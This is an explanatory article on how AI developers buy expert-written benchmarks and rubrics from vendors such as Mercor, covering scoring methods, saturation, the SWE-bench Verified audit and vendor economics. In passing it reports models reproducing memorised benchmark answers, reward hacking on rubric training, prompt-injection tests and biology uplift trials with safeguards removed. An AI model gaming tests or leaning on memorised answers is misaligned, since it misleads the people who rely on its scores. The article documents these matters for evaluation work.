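# Expert-written evaluation data for frontier AI: why developers buy it from outside firms, and how it is sourced and checked

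## What is expert-written evaluation data, and how does it become a score?

Expert-written evaluation data is test material for AI models written by skilled professionals such as doctors, lawyers, bankers, mathematicians and engineers. It consists of tasks and whatever a grader needs to score a model's response. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use benchmarks to compare models and to see whether a new version has improved. They write some of the evaluation data themselves and buy the rest from vendors, outside firms that recruit the experts and deliver finished tasks.

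Older benchmarks looked like exams. MMLU, for example, consists of questions in dozens of subjects, and anyone with the answer key can mark the responses. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes a move from that format toward pieces of actual work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A nursing care plan can't be marked from an answer key, so someone who knows nursing has to write down what a good one contains, or compare two and decide which is better.

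### The parts of a task

A small task from APEX-Agents, a benchmark that the vendor Mercor published in January 2026, has all the usual parts. The instruction is to calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of the company with the ticker symbol KVUE, to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation spreadsheet and the earnings per share from a particular set of annual accounts (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). The division is trivial, but finding the right documents and figures is difficult because each task sits inside a simulated company project with an average of 166 files, plus working mail, chat and calendar programs.

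The expert who writes such a task also supplies a reference answer, which Mercor calls a "gold output", and a rubric. The rubric is a list of criteria, each a short statement that a grader can mark true or false of any response. In APEX-Agents, the grader is another language model, which reads the response but not the steps that led to it, and marks each criterion as met or not met.

Other benchmarks arrange the same parts differently. One is GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the spreadsheet, drawing or report that a professional produced in response (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The average task takes an expert about seven hours. The tested model gets the request and files but not the expert's deliverable.

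### Three ways of scoring

The cheapest method is to compare the response with a known final answer. It suits competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and professional work that ends in a number. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a mock Bloomberg terminal (a financial data service) on which a model must look up five-year growth rates for a list of companies. A program checks the figures. The KVUE task is nearly of this type, but it is scored through a rubric. However, answer matching gives full marks to a right number reached by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in mathematics that therefore adds rubrics to deduct credit for spurious steps.

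Software tasks need test programs to score them. The model receives a code repository with a bug and changes the code, and then a test program runs it. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of such tasks, some of the tests failed before the repair and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. Test programs can also check mechanical instructions in ordinary writing, such as using a certain word five times. They accept any solution that works, including ones the task's author never thought of, but they don't check anything else. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass while a few of them are better engineering.

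Most professional work has no single right answer and can't be tested by running it, so someone must judge it. One way is to use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, explains the idea with a request for a dinner recommendation for a Tuesday night in New York with a vegan friend. Many restaurants would do, but each must be in New York, be open on Tuesdays and serve vegan food. The benchmark's real tasks are much longer. One is to write an investment memo on a facility that raises money for vaccines on the capital markets. One criterion for that task is whether the memo mentions that a breach of the facility's liquidity policy could hurt the facility's credit rating. The experts wrote roughly 15 to 60 such criteria per task.

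The alternative is to compare pieces of work side by side, which is GDPval's main method. An expert from the occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional, and ranks the deliverables. The model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, often with ties added. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three responses per task from each model and had three experts grade each response, which makes 1,980 gradings per model over the 220 tasks in the public part of the benchmark. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

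Given that price, others understandably use a model grader to make the comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) does this on GDPval, hiding from the grader which deliverable came from the AI system and balancing the order in which the two appear.

A side-by-side comparison can capture qualities that are hard to write into a rubric, such as whether a slide looks professional. It can also stay difficult as models improve, because the benchmark's owner can replace the human deliverables with stronger ones once models beat them. But a win rate only measures whether a model's work is better than the human's, so it counts all losses equally, however bad the work is. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts look again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, while about 3% of the losses would have been catastrophic in real use.

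### From points to a percentage

A rubric score needs arithmetic, and the most widely copied version comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics by physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the response should contain, and negative points penalise a fault. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets it out:

score = points of all criteria that apply to the response ÷ sum of the positive points

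Penalties lower the numerator but do not change the denominator. In an invented example, a model drafts a letter to a client about renewing a lease.

| Criterion | Points | The response |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct deadline | +10 | yes |
| Names the clause that sets the deadline | +5 | yes |
| Explains what happens if the client misses it | +5 | no |
| Cites a court decision that does not exist | −8 | yes |

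The letter earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of 20, or 35%. If the expert had set the penalty at −3, the letter would score 12/20, or 60%. If the expert had kept the penalty at −8 but made the third criterion worth 15 points, it would score 7/30, or 23%. Two lawyers who agree on every fact about the letter could still give it very different marks, because the weights reflect each lawyer's opinion of what matters.

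A second letter might name the clause, miss everything else and invent a case. It would score (5 − 8)/20, or −15%. Even papers that model their scoring on HealthBench handle negative scores in different ways. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows a single response to score below zero and raises only a negative final average to zero. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of models that summarise clinical evidence, raises every negative score to zero before averaging. The two letters average 10% under the first rule and 17.5% under the second.

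Some benchmarks use different rules. ProfBench weights its criteria from 1 to 4 by importance. APEX-Agents doesn't weight its criteria, because Vidgen and colleagues consider every one essential. A response passes only if it meets them all, so the first letter fails. The choice of rule changes the headline score considerably. Gemini 3 Flash, the leading model in the APEX-Agents paper, passed 24.0% of tasks but met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task.

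### Repeated attempts

A model often responds differently to the same task, so testers run each task several times. Mean@k is the average score over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task on two attempts out of eight, the task scores 25% on mean@8 and counts as solved for pass@8. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed.

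The three can differ widely. Over eight attempts per task in APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 averaged 23.0%, solved 40.0% of tasks at least once, and solved 11.0% every time. (APEX-Agents calls the average "Pass@1" because it estimates the chance that a single attempt passes.) If every attempt had the same independent 23% chance of success, the model should have solved about 88% of tasks at least once (pass@8 = 1 − (1 − 0.23)^8). It solved far fewer, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks. It could do some tasks reliably, but it failed all eight attempts on 60% of all tasks.

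Anyone comparing published results has to check which measure each one uses, because comparing one model's pass@16 with another's mean@16 makes the first look better. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* (2026) states that its "mean-16" figures are averages, not pass@16. (The mathematics test it uses is also named APEX but is unrelated to Mercor.) Averaging also reduces noise. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that scores varied by one to three percentage points between single runs over the same 480 tasks.

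### When a score stops meaning much

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. APEX-Agents has moved quickly toward saturation. The top score was 24.0% in January 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 82.4% on the leaderboard Mercor has published since then. Mercor revised the benchmark in September, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Contamination means that a model's training data included the tasks or their answers, so its score partly measures memory. The usual protection is a held-out set, which is a set of tasks that the owner keeps from the public and sometimes from developers too. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Mercor benchmark with 400 held-out cases and 100 others released as examples.

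A task error is a fault in the task itself, such as a wrong reference answer or an unclear question, and it can make a model lose points for good work. For 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks, experts who had not written the task solved it from scratch, and they found minor problems in 10%.

### The same task as test and as training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A benchmark consists of tasks and a grader, so it can also be used for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the vendor Scale AI, uses the rubric score directly as the training signal. It points out that answer matching and test programs fit the same scheme, as rubrics with one criterion of weight 1. In one experiment, the researchers divided HealthBench, keeping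 1,000 conversations for testing and training on 3,500 of the others. A small model trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on the test portion, compared with 23.9% when the same model was trained with a grader that gave only an overall mark from 1 to 10. The physicians' criteria were the same kind of data in both portions, and only the researchers' split determined which were used for training and which for testing.

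Scoring and ideal difficulty can differ between benchmarks and training. The training formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the combined size of all the weights, penalties included, and gives credit for each fault avoided. Under that formula, the first lease letter would get 15/28, or 54%, instead of 35%, and a blank page would get 8/28. A benchmark can usefully contain tasks that no model solves yet, but a model learns nothing from a task it fails on every attempt. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, describes the best training task as one that the model fails on a single try but gets right once or twice in sixteen.

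These are adjustments to one product, and buyers and sellers treat it as one. Foody says in the same talk that rubrics and unit tests can serve "either for evals or for training". An employee of one supplier gave Barber and Denain a rough guess that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A founder of another supplier admitted it would be hard to say what customers do with the tasks after delivery.

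Mercor supplies both test tasks and training tasks. The terms of *APEX-Agents 1.1*, its revised public benchmark of 240 tasks, forbid any use in training. Mercor's catalogue page, *Off-the-shelf data*, offers developers 2,620 other tasks under the APEX Agents name to train on, alongside datasets named after other organisations' benchmarks, including GDPval. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that training on 874 tasks of this type nearly doubled an open model's APEX-Agents score. A larger run with 1,928 tasks raised another model's score from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor says that the training tasks had the "same shape" as the benchmark but shared no project files or instructions with it, so this is not contamination in the strict sense. Still, a score of 27% means something different when the model has trained on tasks so similar to the test. In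 Mercor's favour, much of the gain remained when the software tools changed, and the model also improved on Terminal-Bench, an unrelated test of command-line work.

The two uses are also hard to separate in financial accounts. When Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026, Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had spent two years building infrastructure to train and evaluate models, but gave no separate figures for the two. The Information had obtained a financial document from the company that July. A Chinese summary of its story, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), gives revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. This revenue covers both training data and evaluation, and outsiders can't work out from that figure how much was for tests.

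## Why do AI developers commission new tests, and why from outside firms?

AI developers pay for new tests because the many free benchmarks researchers have published stop being informative, sometimes within months, and because much professional work has never had a usable test. Large developers buy tests even though they employ people who could write them.

### Public tests wear out

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On some tests designed to be much harder, scores are now so high that a better model could hardly improve on them. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a note by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level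 mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench.

Safety tests saturate too. Developers publish a system card, which describes tests and risks, with each major model. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because recent models saturate them. Prompt injection is an attack in which hostile text in a web page or e-mail is meant to redirect the model. On the newer test, Astra's average success rate at resisting these attacks was 99.79%, up from 96.23%, so that test is nearly saturated as well. OpenAI has also moved from its standard tests of harmful requests to a set based on difficult real conversations. It built the set around cases that its existing models still handled badly, which leaves room for scores to rise.

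### The case of SWE-bench Verified

It is easy to see from the scores when a test is saturated, but harder to tell whether those scores were sound. OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified is the most fully documented public example of how a widely trusted test failed.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the code that fixed each bug and the tests that came with the fix, so nobody had to write a task from scratch. But the projects' programmers had written those tests to check their own fixes, and passing them often required things that weren't in the bug report. In one task, the bug report is about a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model has to make the function issue a warning with the exact wording the programmers settled on in a discussion the model can't see.

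In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI described how it tried to remove such tasks. It recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had labelled. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. The screening flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 tasks that remained.

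GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of tasks could explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones, so the faulty tasks had understated the model's ability.

SWE-bench Verified scores then became standard in model announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the results. The right-hand column here converts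 its percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 |

A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the solution. One task is to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original programmers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. The test program imports a function of that name, but the task description doesn't mention it. If a model solves the problem with a function called something else, the test program will crash before it has checked anything.

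A wide test checks for work that nobody requested. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three separate faults in a function for modular arithmetic. The description covers only the third fault, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault described and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks, which three reviewers had missed despite a strict rule for removal, make up 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The audit's 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks on which a strong model struggled. Even the minimum is well above an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which was confident that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one.

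OpenAI considers these 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If a model working only from the description fails all of them, it can score at most 83.6%. The leading model had already scored 80.9%, only 2.7 percentage points below that limit, so there was very little further improvement to measure.

### Signs of memorised answers

Some models nevertheless solved tasks they should have failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company had identified as almost impossible. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that is 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. One of these tasks requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled that a parameter of that name had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. The project's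 public release notes included this information.

OpenAI then looked for memorised material in GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the correct fix, and had it question the model under test for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model revealed. In the cases with the strongest signs of contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in its questions, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

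All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks. Given part of one task's description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the fix, including a condition about passwords that was not in that part. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted the programmers' comment there word for word. Given only a task's ID and the benchmark's name, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the corrected pattern for valid usernames.

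These examples show that the models had seen relevant material, but not how much it raised each model's score. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model had memorised. The examples also don't prove that any developer trained on the benchmark itself. The comment that Claude quoted was in the project's source code before the fix, so a model could have learned it from an old copy of the software. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer of tests, because developers train on public code to make models better at programming, and a test drawn from the same code will leak into training data whether or not anyone intends it. When OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks already.

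After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It said it would invest in "original, privately authored benchmarks" and gave GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks, as its example. It called this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". For programming, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro in the meantime, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. The Decoder noted that OpenAI named no replacement that time and instead called on the industry to build new tests.

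OpenAI owns GDPval, so it has an interest here, but the evidence supports its argument fairly well. Writing tasks privately prevents leaks, at least until someone publishes the tasks. The narrow and wide tests arose because the benchmark reused material from people who were fixing software and weren't thinking about testing models. An author who writes a task specifically to test a model can make the description match the tests. The author can still get the answer wrong, though, and the experts paid to look for faults in the 2024 screening didn't find all of them.

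### Work that no program can check

Code can be checked with a test program, though that program may be flawed. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature from The Verge, reports that there is "no universal test" for a legal brief or a consulting analysis. Developers therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, and people who do this work told The Verge that they often spend ten hours or more on one rubric.

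A tax example from *DAYJOB* (2026), by the vendor Surge AI, shows what these professionals add. A client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US law lets homeowners exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The AI agent correctly replied that she met the residence requirement on either date. It did not tell her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale were delayed long enough. The response would have matched an answer key, but a good accountant would have mentioned the deadline, and the test writer has to know that to include it in the test.

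Grading adds to the expense of writing the task. OpenAI trained an automated grader to predict how experts would judge GDPval deliverables, but said in 2025 that the grader was less reliable than the experts and would not replace them.

Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the developer Cohere, questions whether the method can work. Pineau told The Verge that reinforcement learning needs a single measure of success and works poorly when several values conflict. This criticism is mainly about rubrics as a training signal. It applies less strongly to tests, where a rubric's weights still resolve such conflicts according to one expert's opinion.

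### Scores that decide what happens to a model

Developers use benchmarks to decide how to protect a model and whether to release it, as well as to advertise it, so the harm from a faulty one can go beyond misleading advertising. OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, it was using SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level for acting autonomously. A test that measured only half of a model's real ability could have led the company to apply too few safeguards.

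GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI, it encrypted the model's stored copies, restricted access to them, and monitored all use of the model with software tools inside the company. It also paused internal work that did not yet comply. Overestimating a model's capability therefore wastes money and time, while underestimating it can leave a dangerous model poorly guarded.

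Some of these thresholds cannot be tested with an ordinary exam. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for biological and chemical weapons that a model crosses if it could substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross this threshold, citing the model's weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Such evidence comes from specialists who know what their best colleagues can do.

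### What outside firms can reach

Developers often buy expert-written tests from outside firms instead of hiring the experts themselves, partly because the tests cover so many professions. GDPval's 44 occupations include nurse practitioners, property managers, private detectives and film editors, and the people who wrote its tasks averaged 14 years of experience. An AI company already employs many software engineers, but it has no other reason to employ a property manager. Requests to vendors cover an even wider range of fields. Alex Ratner, who runs the data company Snorkel AI, told The Verge about one for woodworking.

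A vendor can spread the cost of finding such people over several customers. Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to an extract from an industry feature published by beSpacific. Few developers would need that many people continuously, and even fewer would need the same mix of professions every month.

Vendors can also find material that developers struggle to get. Companies are reluctant to share their internal files, so vendors approach the people who know the work. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes a Mercor advertisement seeking a startup's chief technology officer or co-founder who could authorise access to a substantial codebase, for evaluations or possibly for training. Models are much less likely to have been trained on a private codebase like that, so it avoids the main weakness of SWE-bench.

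Developers also pay outside firms for routine engineering they would rather not do themselves. An agent that learns to order food online needs a copy of a food-delivery site to practise on, and these copies are slow to build. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the price at about $20,000 per website and wrote that OpenAI had bought hundreds, which comes to at least several million dollars. The copies are mostly for training, but they can also be used for test tasks.

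### Hiring hundreds of people, then none

Demand for this work comes in bursts. In early 2024, Scale AI, then one of the best-known data vendors, needed 1,200 software engineers at once and turned to Mercor, which was still a small staffing agency. A developer that hired that many people itself would have to find them other work when the project ended.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about people who do this work, describes how such flexibility affects them. A writer called Katya in the article joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. The managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and never explained what the material was for. The project paused two days after Katya started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled. Mercor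 next offered her work on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call due 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

This arrangement was efficient for the customer, which could stop a project with hundreds of workers within days without dismissing anyone. The workers carried the risk. Katya, for example, had been counting on the income for the deposit on a flat.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

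Reach and flexibility matter less when the subject is biological weapons or hacking. A developer then needs a few people with rare knowledge whom it can trust with sensitive material, since the test questions and answers may help an attacker. Testers also often need a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a model that declines to answer doesn't reveal whether it knows the answer. The Anthropic system card describes this problem, and several of its biology results come from an earlier "helpful-only" version for that reason.

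One kind of test is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Two vendors, Mercor and SepalAI, supplied the participants, and the professional services firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. Anthropic was the only one of the seven developers the institute compared that had run such a trial.

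By September 2026 Anthropic was working with more specialised partners. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, helped it build two automated tests of biological prediction and design. For one of them, 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology provided the human baseline. Another partner, Frontier Design Group, ran an exercise in which biologists and language-model experts worked together to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent specialists graded their plans.

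Developers also work with outside experts to design tests for products with benign purposes. OpenAI says it worked with industry experts to design benchmarks for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research, in areas such as medicinal chemistry and laboratory protocols.

Specialist tests saturate like the others. Before GPT-5.5 was released, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed it with the Virology Capabilities Test, and the model outperformed every human specialist who had taken the test. SecureBio has since developed a second test modelled on the first, covering methods that a panel of experts chose as necessary for any molecular biology laboratory. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reported that the model's average success rate was 100% in two of the firm's three categories of hacking tasks and 52% in the third, evasion. The people who wrote these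 tests are the obvious choice to write harder ones, so a developer has good reason to keep working with them.

### How much credibility a third party adds

An outside tester can also make a result more believable. When a developer writes a test, runs it and announces that its own model passed, readers have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of its September models itself. It also says outside evaluators tested different versions, and that their input contributed to its risk assessments and launch decisions.

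Outside testers sometimes publish results that are less flattering than a developer would choose. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse over 90%. In the same report, SecureBio thanked OpenAI for the opportunity and said it looked forward to further work with developers. A tester that needs a developer's permission to see unreleased models is less independent than an auditor with a legal right to inspect them.

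A commercial vendor has a further conflict of interest. *Feeding the machine* describes Scale AI's plan for its evaluation business, in which a developer uses the tests to find its model's weaknesses and then buys the missing training data from Scale. A firm in that position earns more when its tests reveal weaknesses. The weaknesses may be real, but the buyer has reason to ask whether they matter outside the test.

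A vendor can also lose its standing quickly, as Scale did after June 2025, when Meta, which trains its own models, bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. Rival developers left because they no longer regarded Scale as neutral. More specifically, according to Kourabi and Patel, they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. The Verge reported that some later returned in some capacity.

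### The case for doing it in-house

A developer's data orders reveal a good deal about its plans. If it suddenly wants 500 tasks in chip design, its supplier can guess what the next model is for. Doing the work in-house limits how many people know about those plans.

Keeping test-writing in-house also limits what a thief can take. Mercor, which has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, suffered a hack and data breach in 2026. A break-in at a shared supplier can expose material from several competitors, including tests that are only useful while they stay private. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the security problem behind the Mercor breach could shape competition between the two countries, because specialised datasets account for much of American models' lead. A developer can also be hacked, but it is responsible for its own security.

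Quality can also suffer when a buyer can't see who is doing the work. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese data companies pass orders down through layers of subcontractors. On one order worth 5 million yuan, the price per item had fallen to between 1.5 and 3 yuan by the end of the chain. The suppliers prepared the first 5% of the data carefully and padded out the rest. Some data companies also created benchmarks and sold developers training packages from the same source, which would raise scores without making models more useful. Large buyers have responded by measuring whether each supplier's data improves a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't. The article relies partly on unnamed people in the industry, and it is about China, so it doesn't show that American vendors behave this way.

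Cost can favour either buying from outside firms or doing the work in-house. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI was building its own human data team to avoid paying vendors' margins, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had hired "AI tutors" directly since it launched. They believe Anthropic instead worked with more than a dozen suppliers of training environments, often as a new firm's first customer. Competition among suppliers should bring prices down, and investors in these startups bear some of the cost. But Anthropic has reportedly had to impose common technical standards and build a platform to manage so many suppliers. Google has less need to buy simulated office software because it already owns Docs, Sheets and Drive. Much of this is the analysts' judgment, and the companies have disclosed little about how they buy.

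Developers combine in-house and outside work. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI wrote the reviewing rules and trained the 93 developers who applied them. Kourabi and Patel also describe Feather, an internal platform OpenAI uses to process contractors' work. A developer can handle the design and final checks itself and pay a vendor to find the experts. This gives it much of the control it would have in-house without having to recruit from dozens of professions.

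### Does all this buying mean that models generalise poorly?

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told The Verge that if models were becoming generally capable, they should need less human data as they improved, because they could use what they learned in one field to work in another. Developers were instead buying more data, for increasingly specific purposes. Kang expects high-quality human data in each field to become the main limit on progress, with companies buying new data whenever they want to automate another task.

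Developers spend heavily on human data. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that it cost about 3.1 times as much in 2024 as the computing power used to train that year's leading models. The comparison is rough because they counted the entire revenue of data companies but only the final training runs of released models, leaving out the cost of research and of building data centres. The ratio would be lower if it included all the computing needed to produce a model.

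Brendan Foody of Mercor agrees with Kang about the cause. "Reinforcement learning has a limited generalization radius," Foody told The Verge, so developers need evaluations for everything they want to improve. Mercor sells those evaluations, so Foody is not a neutral source, but his claim gets some support from OpenAI, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with additional training, and OpenAI reports that it is better than the original at biology but about the same elsewhere. If GPT-5.5 could have picked up that biology from its general training, OpenAI would have had less reason to make a separate model.

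Rising purchases of tests do little to support Kang's view, because they would be expected whether or not models generalise. A developer needs tests of unfamiliar work to find out whether its model generalises, and a model that does will saturate those tests sooner, so the developer will need new ones. Rising purchases of training data are better evidence for Kang's view, but they could also be rising because each dataset now improves models enough to be worth its price.

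Experts' growing difficulty in finding tasks that models fail also suggests that models learn more than the particular tasks they are given. In The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, one linguist said he could think of three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model failed, but only one or two that GPT-5 failed. If GPT-5 had only memorised old tasks, new ones that it failed should have been as easy to find as before. This is one person's experience in one field, though, and OpenAI had been paying experts to teach its models that field.

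A fairer test of Kang's view would use new tasks from professions for which a developer had bought no training data. Outsiders can commission the tasks, but they can't tell which professions qualify because developers don't publish what data they have bought.

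## Who supplies the experts, and how are they recruited, screened and paid?

Developers disclose little about their purchases, so most public information about the trade comes from vendors, investors and the people who do the work. Many vendors started in another business. Mercor was a hiring platform for software engineers, Turing was a staffing agency, Handshake ran a job site for students, and Invisible Technologies had a personal-assistant bot that passed errands to workers overseas. Each could reach many people quickly, and AI developers were willing to pay well for that.

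### From image labels to rubrics

The trade began with work that almost anyone could do. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an early crowdsourcing site, thousands of people labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies. Scale AI later built its own platform, where workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for companies developing self-driving cars.

Training chatbots required better-qualified workers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its responses, and a rater without medical training can't reliably tell good medical advice from bad. Surge AI grew by meeting this demand. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter, where he was dismayed by the mislabelled data that vendors delivered. According to *Feeding the machine*, Surge recruited more selectively than Scale and paid better, at around $30 an hour.

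Developers then began asking professionals to write the tasks and rubrics themselves. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, describes the change in 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on data companies in China and the United States. Labelling spam or stop signs required only diligence, but Mercor later hired people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard, and mathematics olympiad medallists, to write solutions and scoring standards. Now even being good at Python may not be enough, and Mercor also wants to see how a programmer connects a customer-management system to a company's other tools, because the tasks and scoring are based on such work.

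Chen says demand for the older, cheaper kinds of data is still rising, and a vendor may have specialists on one project and thousands of people tagging videos on another. You therefore can't tell much about who worked on a particular order from the surgeons and Supreme Court litigators a vendor advertises.

### What Scale lost, and why

Google was Scale's largest customer when Meta bought a stake in it for $14.3 billion. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a syndicated Reuters report, said that Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, about a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the deal becoming public, Google was talking to Scale's rivals. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI wanted to leave. Customers were more worried about Meta because they often gave Scale prototype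 products as well as data. Their contracts allowed them to move quickly.

OpenAI gave a different reason for winding down its work with Scale. A spokesperson said the company had started doing so before the Meta deal because it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief financial officer had said the company intended to keep working with Scale. By September, Scale's interim chief executive was naming OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI as current customers.

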